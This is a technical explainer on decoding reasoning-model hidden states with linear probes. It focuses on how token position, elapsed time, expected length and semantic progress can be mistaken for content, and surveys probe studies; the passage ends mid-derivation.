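# Separating position and elapsed time from content when decoding a language model's reasoning

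## How a model's reasoning is decoded from its hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Many current models write a long reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before they give an answer. As a model writes, it also computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that never appear in the output. Researchers train simple classifiers on these hidden states to learn what the model is working on at a given moment, such as which intermediate value it has just computed. But hidden states also carry information about the model's position in the text. A classifier meant to detect some part of the reasoning can therefore score well by detecting position instead, and a good score alone does not show which one it detected.

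### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A hidden state is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

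Nearly all of these models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the hidden state where it might have replaced it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next (leaving out some rescaling) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

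where $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention term has gone in. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, so attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It works by matching. The model computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it may look at. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the current token's hidden state. Each layer runs many such computations side by side, and each of these "heads" has its own learned matrices.

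The causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the hidden state at token 500 depends only on the first 500 tokens. This state is also the sum of everything the lower layers have added, so the same vector contains the token's identity, information copied from earlier tokens, and partial results.

Reasoning traces supply a lot of these vectors. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 100 mathematics problems from 15 models. The reasoning models whose traces they could see averaged roughly 8,800 to 12,900 tokens per problem, compared with 690 for GPT-4o, which answers without a separate trace.

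### How position gets in

Nothing in a dot product between a query and a key depends on word order, so designers have to supply order some other way. The usual method is rotary position encoding; Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 all rely on it, according to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025). The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$, then the score between a query $q$ at $m$ and a key $k$ at $n$ is

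$$\langle R(m)q,\; R(n)k\rangle = q^\top R(n-m)\,k .$$

The attention score depends on the two positions only through their difference, $n-m$. The same query and key, ten tokens apart, get the same score at the start of a text and a thousand tokens in. From this formula alone, one might expect a model to have no information about a token's absolute position, its index counted from the start.

It does have that information, and much of it comes in through the causal mask. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point to the softmax. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives token $j$, the attention weight is

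$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{k=0}^{i}\exp(\ell_{ik})},$$

and the sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms, one for each token visible from position $i$. Take the simplest case, a head whose scores are all equal. Every visible token then gets a weight of $1/(i+1)$, so the first token's share is a half at the second token and a hundredth at the hundredth. The first token attends only to itself, which makes its hidden state a fixed function of whatever token stands there, and in Llama and Mistral models that is always the same beginning-of-text marker. A shrinking share of a constant vector is a usable clock, though one that loses resolution as the text goes on.

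Ruscio and colleagues measured how much variation in attention is explained by absolute position beyond what relative offset explains. Removing the mask reduced this amount to 9–35% of its original size in three models, and they attribute the remainder to position information already present in the hidden states. The effect was concentrated in the first five tokens and small after about 25. However, a classifier on the hidden state may recover position that attention barely reflects, so this measurement doesn't show that position is negligible in traces of ten thousand tokens.

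In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no position encoding, then trained a small network to predict each token's index, from 0 to 1,023, from its hidden state. The predictions were no better than random at the first layer, but the model became position-aware within four layers. By the middle layers, the predictions were about as good as for a model with learned position vectors, though they became less precise later in the text. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before the current one. Models with neither a causal mask nor a position encoding failed to train, which supports this conjecture. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear classifiers can also recover how far through a reasoning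 model's trace a token lies.

### Linear probes

The classifier in most of this work is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and for a yes-or-no question squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h + b).$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple to limit how much of the answer it can compute itself.

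Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a full recipe. They took hidden states from the traces of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks. They pasted each state into a second run in which the same model had to answer at once, and labelled the state 1 if that run then gave the right answer and 0 if it did not. Before training they rescaled every dimension to a common mean and spread. Training then chose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

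$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label. The first term punishes confident wrong predictions, and the second keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit accidents of the training data.

Mehrafarin and Konstas score their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5, however rare the positives are, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure because only 17% of the Llama states were labeled 1, so always predicting 0 would be right 83% of the time. The probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

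These scores come from questions that the probe had not seen in training. Mehrafarin and Konstas split the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. They held out whole questions rather than random tokens because neighbouring tokens in a trace share the same problem, names and numbers, and most of the earlier text, so their hidden states are strongly correlated. With token 300 in the training set and token 301 in the test set, a probe can succeed by recognising the problem. This risk is greatest when the label is the same for the whole trace, such as whether the final answer is right. They had 1.77 million Llama states per layer but only 9,120 questions, and the number of questions better indicates how much independent evidence there is.

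A careless split inflates the score more on some datasets than on others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compared both ways of splitting on Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that the scores differed by at most two percentage points. But that study joined the states from three tokens into one example and had only about three examples per question, so its data contained far fewer near-duplicates than the data for a probe on every token would.

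Mehrafarin and Konstas used pooled probes, each trained on states from many positions. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, instead used position-specific probes, training a separate one for every token position and layer. They could do this because their arithmetic problems all followed fixed templates, so the twentieth token, for example, played the same role in every trace.

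Neuroscientists had analyzed brain recordings this way for years. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the faint magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in the brain. Either method yields a table of numbers with one row per sensor and one column per moment. The hidden states of one layer over a trace form a similar table, with one row per dimension and one column per token. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes how to train one classifier on each time slice and plot its score, which shows when a piece of information is present in the recording. In one MEG experiment, classifiers could tell an unexpected sound from a repeated one between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after it began. The comparison is limited because experimenters can align their recordings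 to the start of the sound, whereas free-form traces on different problems have no shared timing.

### Decodable does not mean used

A high AUROC shows that a linear rule can recover a variable from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that variable. Barez and colleagues note that a state may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that, in models trained on language tasks, probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even when the model could not use that property for its task.

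Kudo and colleagues found a case of this in arithmetic. In problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", their probes recovered the value of B from Qwen 2.5 7B with about 50% accuracy while the model was still processing the problem statement, and with 100% accuracy once it was writing its trace. They then replaced hidden states in one run with states from a different problem, a method known as activation patching, and watched whether the output followed. Patching the equation for B in the problem statement had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B. Patching the same equation in the trace, just before that value, did change it. (Some models outside the Qwen family showed a weak effect from the problem statement.)

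Another test is erasure. The researcher removes the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the model probably relied on something along that direction. If it does not, less follows, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

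Decodability is enough for some purposes. An alarm for dangerous behaviour, for example, needs a signal that correlates with the behaviour, whether or not the signal causes it. But the correlation has to hold in new conditions, and ensuring that requires knowing what the probe has detected. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, far above chance in a test against shuffled labels, but differences in task format explained the entire result.

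### When a probe tells the time

Position can mislead a probe in the same way, and within a trace it is harder to avoid than format because every token has a position. For example, a probe meant to detect when a model is checking its work could instead detect how late a token comes in the trace. Li and colleagues sorted the sentences of their traces by function and found that checking becomes steadily more common towards the end. In DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, checking made up about 10% of all tokens.

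A rough calculation shows how well position alone could predict checking. If the chance that a token belongs to a checking step rises linearly from zero at the start of the trace to 20% at the end, the overall rate is the same 10%. Ranking tokens only by how late they come, without using hidden states, then gives an AUROC of 0.69. If all the checking is instead spread evenly over the second half, the AUROC is 0.78. A probe that scored 0.78 on this task might have found a representation of checking, or it might only track how late each token comes.

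Testing a probe on held-out whole questions does not show whether it detects checking or only position, because checking comes late in the new traces too. An ordinary shuffle of the labels does not show this either, because it breaks their link to position as well as their link to content. The two kinds of probe would give different outputs on a trace in which the model checks its second line before writing the third, or on one that runs for thousands of tokens without any checking.

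Mehrafarin and Konstas found the reverse pattern, in which early states in a trace led to the right answer more often than late ones. A probe could therefore have scored well by inferring a state's position and predicting the success rate at that position. The researchers trained control probes to measure how much of the score this could explain.

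## Position, elapsed time, progress and content

The position that a probe may detect in place of content can be measured in several ways, and a token can be early by one measure and late by another. In a finished trace of $m$ tokens, numbered from 1 to $m$, a token's absolute position is its index $k$, its relative position is $k/m$, and the remaining length is $r=m-k$. If an event of interest, such as the model computing an intermediate value, happens at token $k_0$, the elapsed time at token $k$ is $k-k_0$. The table compares token 100 in two traces, a short one where the event happened at token 40 and a long one where it happened at token 90.

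| Quantity | Formula | Trace of 100 tokens | Trace of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | $k$ | 100 | 100 |
| Elapsed time | $k-k_0$ | 60 | 10 |
| Relative position | $k/m$ | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Remaining length | $r=m-k$ | 0 | 300 |
| Semantic progress | $V_k=P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{first }k\text{ tokens})$ | depends on the text | depends on the text |

Both tokens have the same absolute position, but one is at the end of the short trace and the other is a quarter of the way through the long one.

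The text so far determines absolute position and elapsed time, but relative position and remaining length depend on $m$, which nobody knows until the model stops. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at token 100 cannot contain $m$, only information that helps to forecast it. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* measured the resulting uncertainty by cutting each of 500 mathematics traces at six points and having the model finish every cut trace eight times. The relative position of a cut differed from its average over the eight endings by 0.027 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.065 for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The same text and hidden state therefore correspond to a range of values of $k/m$, so no probe could predict it exactly.

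One remedy is to replace the actual ending with the expected one. If $\tau$ is the number of tokens the model would go on to write, the same paper defines progress as

$$\mathrm{progress}(k)=\frac{k}{k+\mathbb{E}[\tau]}.$$

Suppose that at token 100 the model is equally likely to write 100 or 300 more tokens. The expected number of remaining tokens is 200, so progress is one third, although the relative position will turn out to be either 0.5 or 0.25. Progress can also fall. If the model finds a mistake at token 101 and now needs 500 more tokens on average, progress drops to 0.17, whereas $k/m$ never drops. However, this definition still depends only on length and doesn't measure whether the tokens accomplish anything.

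### What the data cannot separate

Absolute position, remaining length and total length satisfy $k+r=m$, and this limits what any analysis can find out about them. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the three drives some coordinate $y$ of the hidden state, and fits

$$y=a+b_k k+b_r r+b_m m .$$

Adding any number $s$ to $b_k$ and $b_r$ and subtracting it from $b_m$ changes the prediction by $s(k+r-m)$, which is zero, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. A coordinate that rises by one with every token could be a clock, with $b_k=1$ and the others zero, or a forecast of total length minus a countdown, with $b_m=1$, $b_r=-1$ and $b_k=0$. More data will not help, because both descriptions give the same value at every token of every trace.

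Statisticians who study populations have the same problem with age, period and cohort, since a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that nobody can estimate the three linear effects without a constraint from outside the data, although the data do determine the non-linear effects. Software may hide the problem, because a penalty on large weights, which most probes have, picks out a single solution when the data alone do not. If the coordinate above is a plain clock, a light penalty gives weights of 2/3 on $k$, −1/3 on $r$ and 1/3 on $m$, which looks like evidence for all three. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) uses simulated data to show the bias that this kind of penalty causes.

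Curved effects are easier to separate. If a coordinate changes sharply over the first 20 tokens of every trace and then stays level, no linear function of $r$ and $m$ can reproduce that pattern. Relative position is also not a linear function of $k$ and $m$, so comparing traces of different lengths can separate a code for $k$ from a code for $k/m$. *Temporal scaling of human scalp-recorded potentials*, an EEG study of people timing intervals, uses this difference to fit brain responses that last a fixed time together with a response that stretches to fill the whole interval. In simulated data, this method recovered both kinds of response, whereas conventional averaging obscured the stretched one. But the separation is lost on a log scale, because $\log(k/m)=\log k-\log m$ is an exact linear dependence.

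Within a single trace, these quantities are even harder to separate because $m$ is constant. Relative position is then $k$ times a constant, elapsed time is $k$ minus a constant, and remaining length is a constant minus $k$. Anything that rises steadily through the trace is perfectly correlated with all of them, so even ten thousand tokens from one trace can't show which one a hidden state follows. Researchers need traces of different lengths, but across such traces, position can be correlated with difficulty. Models tend to write long traces on hard problems, and only long traces reach token 5,000, so a late absolute position suggests that the problem is hard.

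Training a separate probe at each position does not solve this either. At token 100, remaining length is $m-100$, so a probe for remaining length there is a probe for total length. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow length instructions, probes the two ends of a response. At the first generated token, $k$ is the same for every response, so a probe that predicts the final length must use a forecast. At the last token, $k=m$, so a probe needs only absolute position to recover the length. *LARFT* decodes the length at the last token from the second layer onwards and interprets this as a running count. This description is reasonable, but the finding is about position, and the causal mask already supplies some position information.

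### Progress measured by sampling

Semantic progress must be measured differently. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut a trace after some number of tokens, let the model finish it 128 times, and counted how many of these completions, called rollouts, reached the correct answer. The fraction of correct rollouts estimates $V_k$, with a standard error of at most about four percentage points.

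They proved that, among traces that end in the right answer, the average of $V_k$ never falls as $k$ grows. A short calculation shows that this comes from selecting the correct traces. Let $p$ be the model's overall chance of success on a problem. Averaged over all traces, $V_k$ equals $p$ at every position, because it is always a forecast of the same event. Among successful traces, the average is $\mathbb{E}[V_k^2]/p$, which grows as the forecasts spread out towards 0 and 1. Keeping only correct traces therefore builds a link between position and semantic progress into a dataset.

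Individual traces often do not follow even this average. Bachmann and colleagues tested six models on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and examined correct traces on problems that the model did not always solve. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of these traces had a curve that counted as monotonic. For Qwen3-0.6B, 41% included a sharp drop, typically while the model followed an unproductive approach. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20% stayed near zero until a late jump, which the researchers link to lucky guesses. The token count rises as usual during all these stretches.

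The progress made by a step is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed this difference as a reward for training models, and pointed out that it depends on which model does the rollouts. A very strong model can recover from almost any beginning, so a useful step and a restatement of the question both score about zero. They also score about zero with a very weak model, because it fails after either one. Semantic progress therefore depends on both the text and the model, and someone decoding a model's own reasoning would normally want that model's rollouts.

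Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, also measure how much a step shortens the expected path to the end, after subtracting the step's own length. A step that goes exactly as expected scores zero. In their worked example, a small model counts the integers between 100 and 200 that leave the same remainder on division by 6 and by 8. A step beginning "But wait, hold on" leaves the success rate unchanged and lengthens the expected path by 620 tokens. Each success rate comes from ten rollouts, so the reported changes of 0.1 for other steps amount to one rollout and may be noise.

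The difference between length and progress is clearest once the model has found the answer. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, had a language model read finished traces and mark the earliest step at which the correct answer appeared. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the median was 0.327 of the way through the trace, so in half of its traces about two thirds or more of the steps came after the correct answer had appeared. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the median was 0.427. Both models varied widely from trace to trace, and a model may not have settled on the answer when it first appeared. The fractions are of steps (stretches of text between blank lines), so the fractions in tokens could differ.

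Tu and colleagues train a linear regressor to predict remaining length, which they use as a stand-in for how difficult the problem still is. But remaining length necessarily falls at every step, even when the reasoning goes wrong. And when the answer is already present a third of the way through, a large remaining length may reflect only how much checking the model will do.

Labeling each step by whether the answer has appeared yet also produces a label correlated with elapsed time, because it switches from 0 to 1 once and never switches back. If the answer is equally likely to appear first anywhere in the trace, ranking tokens by relative position alone gives an AUROC of 0.83. Tu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this label and got high accuracy, but found that it had often learned to detect closing phrases such as "Final answer" instead of the point at which the model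 had solved the problem. Using the network to stop the model early sometimes cut off a trace that would have corrected a wrong first conclusion.

### Content

Content means the task variables that a hidden state represents. These variables change in different ways over a trace, which affects how easily position can be mistaken for them.

Some probe targets are fixed facts, such as the numbers given in the problem. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) probes for each input of a task in which the model updates a state once per input. An input has the same value at every token of a trace, so position and elapsed time, which change from token to token, predict it poorly. They can predict a fixed fact better if it affects the length of the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probes for whether the final verdict in a logic puzzle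 is true or false, giving every step of a trace the same label. If false statements took longer to refute, late tokens would come mostly from false cases, and position would predict the verdict.

Other variables are running values, which the model updates as it works. In the state-updating task, these are the current state and the next one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* also uses bracket sequences, where the running value is depth, the number of brackets opened but not yet closed. Depth doesn't rise steadily with position, but position still constrains it. After $k$ brackets, the depth is at most $k$, and it is odd exactly when $k$ is odd. A sufficiently flexible probe with access to position could use both facts to help predict depth without any information about which brackets appeared.

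The current operation is the type of content most easily confused with position, because solutions tend to follow an order. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divided each trace into 50 equal intervals and predicted the operation from the interval alone. This worked well for extracting information from the problem, which happens early, and for stating the final answer, which happens at the end. Probes on hidden states did better for every operation in all three models, so relative position doesn't account for everything they detect. But relative position is only one measure of progress, and it doesn't determine how many tokens remain. The last of 50 intervals covers 10 tokens in a trace of 500 and 200 tokens in a trace of 10,000. If the final answer always takes up the last 30 tokens, the number of remaining tokens predicts it perfectly, but the interval doesn't. A probe could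 therefore beat this baseline by using information about remaining length, even if the hidden state didn't represent the operation.

### A loop counter

How a researcher should handle position depends on how it relates to the content. Position may be a confounder. For example, checking steps tend to come late, so a probe for checking can use position instead of the content. Position may also be a cause, or a proxy for one, when the content builds up as the model writes. Or it may be part of the content, when the variable is itself a count of tokens or steps. Controlling for position removes an error in the first case, but it removes some or all of the real signal in the other two.

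Consider a model that repeats a procedure and keeps count of the passes. If every pass takes $c$ tokens and the loop starts at token $k_0$, the counter is

$$i=1+\left\lfloor\frac{k-k_0}{c}\right\rfloor ,$$

which is elapsed time in coarser units. If all the traces share the same $k_0$ and $c$, the counter has only one value at each position. Holding position fixed then leaves nothing to decode, and a probe that scores at chance under this control says nothing about whether the model has a counter. The remedy is to change the task. If some passes take 12 tokens and others 40, or if some loops start counting from 7, then traces at the same position have different counts. Position is now only a confounder, and removing it leaves the differences that a real counter has to track.

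A probe for remaining length may instead learn to read the current number in a count. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict remaining length from hidden states. In two of their datasets, the prompt asks the model to count up or down, which fixes the length in advance. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on counting down was off by about 4 tokens on new examples of the same task. The same probe was off by 184 tokens on counting up, where always guessing the median gave an error of 118. In a countdown, the number just written nearly determines how much is left, but the relationship is less direct when counting up. A probe that had learned to convert the current number into a remaining length would fail in about this way, though the result does not prove that this happened.

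Elapsed time can itself be the content a researcher wants to study. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the number of characters since the last line break and the distance left to the edge, and they confirmed by intervening on the hidden states that it uses both to decide when to start a new line. Elapsed time and remaining length within the line are therefore content in this task, but absolute position in the document is not, since the fortieth character calls for the same treatment on line 3 as on line 30. A researcher could remove absolute position and leave the mechanism intact, but removing the count since the last line break would remove part of what is being studied.

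### "Two steps left"

If every solution in a task has five steps, a model could represent "two steps left" by subtracting the steps so far, and the representation would carry no information beyond position. The model may also be able to infer the length from the prompt. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) notes that in parity problems the length of the reasoning is usually proportional to the length of the input, so a probe can predict it even if the model hasn't planned the individual steps. The same study found only limited foresight when it tested whether probes could predict the future tokens themselves. The correct token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two steps, and prediction further ahead worked only on tasks with a regular pattern.

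A plan can also be wrong, which distinguishes it from the actual remaining length. Merzouk and colleagues tracked their probe's estimate through the solutions that Qwen3-4B wrote to school mathematics problems. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which usually begins a correction, but fell by an average of 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The actual remaining length falls by exactly one at every token. In one trace, the estimate went from 71 to 277 while about 800 tokens remained. The rise may mean that the model now expects more work, but the probe may just give weight to the word "Wait" itself. The researchers say their comparison cannot exclude this.

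A countdown from the length forecast at the end of the prompt is a better control than the actual remaining length. Subtracting the countdown removes information available from the prompt and elapsed time, and keeps the revisions the model makes as it works. Subtracting whatever the actual remaining length explains would discard every correct part of the plan and keep its mistakes. In the five-step task the model makes no revisions, so subtracting the countdown would leave nothing, which is a flaw in the task's design rather than in the control.

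### Confidence that grows

Suppose, finally, that a model becomes more confident as it works through a problem and results accumulate. Confidence then rises with position for a good reason. Position is not quite the cause, since a thousand tokens of filler would advance the clock and add no evidence, but in ordinary traces it stands in for the work done. Write the confidence of trace $j$ at token $k$ as

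$$C_{j,k}=g(k)+u_{j,k},$$

where $g(k)$ is the average over traces at that position and $u_{j,k}$ is how far this trace is ahead or behind. Holding position fixed removes $g$ and keeps $u$. If $g$ accounts for 80% of the variation in confidence, a probe that tracks confidence perfectly has only the other 20% left to show for it, and with a small sample or noisy labels it could look like a failure.

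The variation that remains after controlling for position is still the most useful part for distinguishing confidence from elapsed time. The curves that Bachmann and colleagues measured suggest that plenty remains, at least on hard problems, since traces stall, drop and jump at different points. However, the quantity they measured, $V_k$, depends on the correct answer, so it is not a measure of confidence. A model that has settled firmly on a wrong answer may have high confidence and a $V_k$ near zero. Such traces are useful for testing probes, because a probe for confidence and a probe for semantic progress should give different readings on them even at the same position.

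The probe's score at a fixed position is therefore a conservative test of whether the hidden state contains confidence at all. If the score is above chance, position alone cannot explain it. If it is at chance, the probe may have been detecting only position, or the traces may have gained confidence in such similar ways that they differed little at any given position. Comparing tokens at the same position where the same model has made different amounts of progress, such as token 500 in a quick solution and in a stalled one, would help distinguish these explanations.

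## Evidence that models represent how far along they are

Several groups have trained probes to predict position in order to test whether a reasoning model estimates how far through its trace it is, and whether that estimate helps determine when it stops. They usually target relative position, $k/m$. A probe could predict this for several reasons. The hidden state may contain absolute position, and a token at index 9,000 is usually near the end. It may also contain a forecast of the trace's length, based on how long similar problems usually take. The probe may detect wording, because traces tend to open by restating the problem and close with phrases such as "final answer". Or the state may represent semantic progress, which is probably what most people mean by "how far along".

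### Probes for relative position

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two open models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, both of which DeepSeek had trained on traces from R1. They took 30 problems from each of two datasets, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school word problems), and had each model write five responses to every problem. (Their appendix gives 80 training problems for MATH-500.) They labelled each token with its relative position and fitted a linear regressor to the last layer's hidden states:

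$$\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum\left(\theta\cdot h-\frac{k}{m}\right)^2 .$$

They call $\theta$ the thinking progress vector. Its predictions on held-out problems were noisy from token to token, but after smoothing they followed the true position closely enough to drive a progress bar. A small two-layer network did no better. A recurrent network, which processes the states in order, did better and worked on GSM8K after training only on MATH-500. However, a recurrent network can count tokens by itself, so its success is weak evidence about what the hidden states contain.

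The linear regressor's error stayed low for both short and long traces. This makes absolute position alone an unlikely explanation, since a predictor that assumed every trace had average length would overestimate progress on long traces and underestimate it on short ones. However, Eisenstadt and colleagues did not compare the regressor with a position-only baseline. An effect of wording is harder to rule out, because the predicted progress tended to fall at words like "again", "hmm" and "wait", and to rise at "right", "so" and "okay". In one trace it dropped at token 665, where the model started solving the problem again by a different method. Like the jump that Merzouk and colleagues found at "Wait", these changes could reflect a revised estimate or only a response to the words.

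*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* describes a much larger test. The researchers collected one trace per model for each of 25,175 mathematics problems, divided each trace into ten equal bins, and trained linear probes to predict a token's bin. Guessing gets 10%. They trained only on traces of up to 16K tokens and kept the longer ones as a separate test. These are the results for the probes at the middle layer:

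| Model | Accuracy, up to 16K tokens | Accuracy, over 16K | Average error in bins, up to 16K | Average error in bins, over 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 1.6 | 3.0 |

A probe that acts as an absolute clock, tracking only the token's index, would mislabel most of a long trace. If it has learned that traces end around token 6,000, then on a trace of 20,000 tokens it puts everything after token 5,400 in the last bin. It is right for the first 600 tokens and the last 2,000, or 13% of the trace. DeepScaleR's score fits this, although a probe with almost no information would score nearly as high. The probes for the two Qwen models did better than the clock in this example, so they probably had some other information.

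The probes were also most certain near the beginning and end of a trace. Distinctive openings and endings would produce this pattern. A representation of absolute position would explain the certainty at the beginning but not at the end, because traces end at different positions.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, decoded the step number instead. They prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and took the hidden state just before each marker. A classifier could tell the state before step 1 from all the others with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and classifiers for later steps got above 90% in the deeper layers. This is expected, because the model is about to write the number and can attend to the previous one. But the same classifiers also worked on solutions in other formats, most of them without numbers,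 where their best-layer accuracy was above 84% for every step. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels got 59%. The printed numerals therefore don't explain the result, but absolute position still could, because later steps come later in the text. The shuffled-label control doesn't rule this out, since shuffling also breaks the link between step number and position.

### Comparisons with length baselines

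The ten-bin probe study also compared its probes with simple baselines, on traces from mathematics benchmarks. One baseline divides the token's index by the average length of traces on the same benchmark. On traces of up to 16K tokens, the best of six probes for Qwen3-0.6B had an average error of 19 percentage points, compared with 24 for this baseline. For DeepScaleR, the errors were 16 and 19. These gains are modest, and slightly overstated because they come from the best of six probes.

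The models differ more clearly on the longer traces. For Qwen3-4B, the best probe was off by 14 points and the baseline by 37. Typical length can't explain what this probe detected, though the test had only 40 traces. For DeepScaleR, the probe and the baseline were both off by 32 points.

The same researchers then fine-tuned the models to write a progress percentage after each paragraph of reasoning. Since the reports came at fairly regular intervals, a model could learn to continue the series without using the content, so in some training runs the researchers hid up to half of the earlier reports. The table shows the average errors of models trained this way, as fractions of the trace. Besides mathematics, it covers five kinds of logic puzzle from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark.

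| Estimate | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's report | 0.162 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.256 |
| Index ÷ mean length for the task | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Index ÷ median length for the task | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Previous report, continued at the same pace | 0.168 | 0.291 | 0.157 | 0.260 |

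On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's reports were clearly better than the length baselines, even though these baselines use the actual lengths of the test traces, which no forecaster would have. But the reports were barely better than continuing the previous report at the same pace. Each new paragraph therefore changed the estimate very little, although small changes can add up over a long trace. The smaller Qwen model did worse than dividing by the mean length.

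The puzzles help to distinguish length from semantic progress. The fine-tuned models solved at most 1.8% of them, so in most traces the chance of a correct answer was probably near zero throughout. Qwen3-4B's reports still tracked relative position about as well as they did in mathematics, so they were not measuring progress towards a correct answer.

Merzouk and colleagues compared their remaining-length probes with a stricter baseline, a countdown that starts from the response length predicted at the end of the prompt and drops by one with each token generated. A probe can beat this countdown only by using information that appears during the response. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, always guessing the median was off by 70 tokens, the countdown by 44, and the probe by 37. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, roughly tied in two,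 and lost in five. Two of the losses were on OpenThoughts, the dataset with the longest reasoning traces.

The 7-token gain on GSM8K is evidence that hidden states contain information beyond an initial length prediction and a count of the tokens generated so far. That information could be a revised estimate of the length, but it could also come from wording, because a hidden state in the middle of a closing sentence indicates that the end is near. Merzouk and colleagues also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens and discarded the unfinished ones, so the result may not extend to traces of ten thousand tokens.

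### One turn per trace

Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, describe the shape of the progress signal. They recorded hidden states from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen models on GSM8K and on a recursive arithmetic task, found the directions along which the states varied most, and decomposed the path along those directions into waves. The strongest wave completed exactly one cycle over the trace and grew from layer to layer. They call this path the Progress Helix.

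One turn per trace sounds like a clock for relative position, but much simpler paths can produce it. Let $t=k/m$ run from 0 to 1. Suppose one coordinate of the state rises steadily, as $t$ does, and another rises until the middle and falls back, as $t(1-t)$ does. Written as sums of waves, these are

$$t=\frac12-\frac1\pi\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\sin 2\pi nt}{n},\qquad t(1-t)=\frac16-\frac1{\pi^2}\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\cos 2\pi nt}{n^2}.$$

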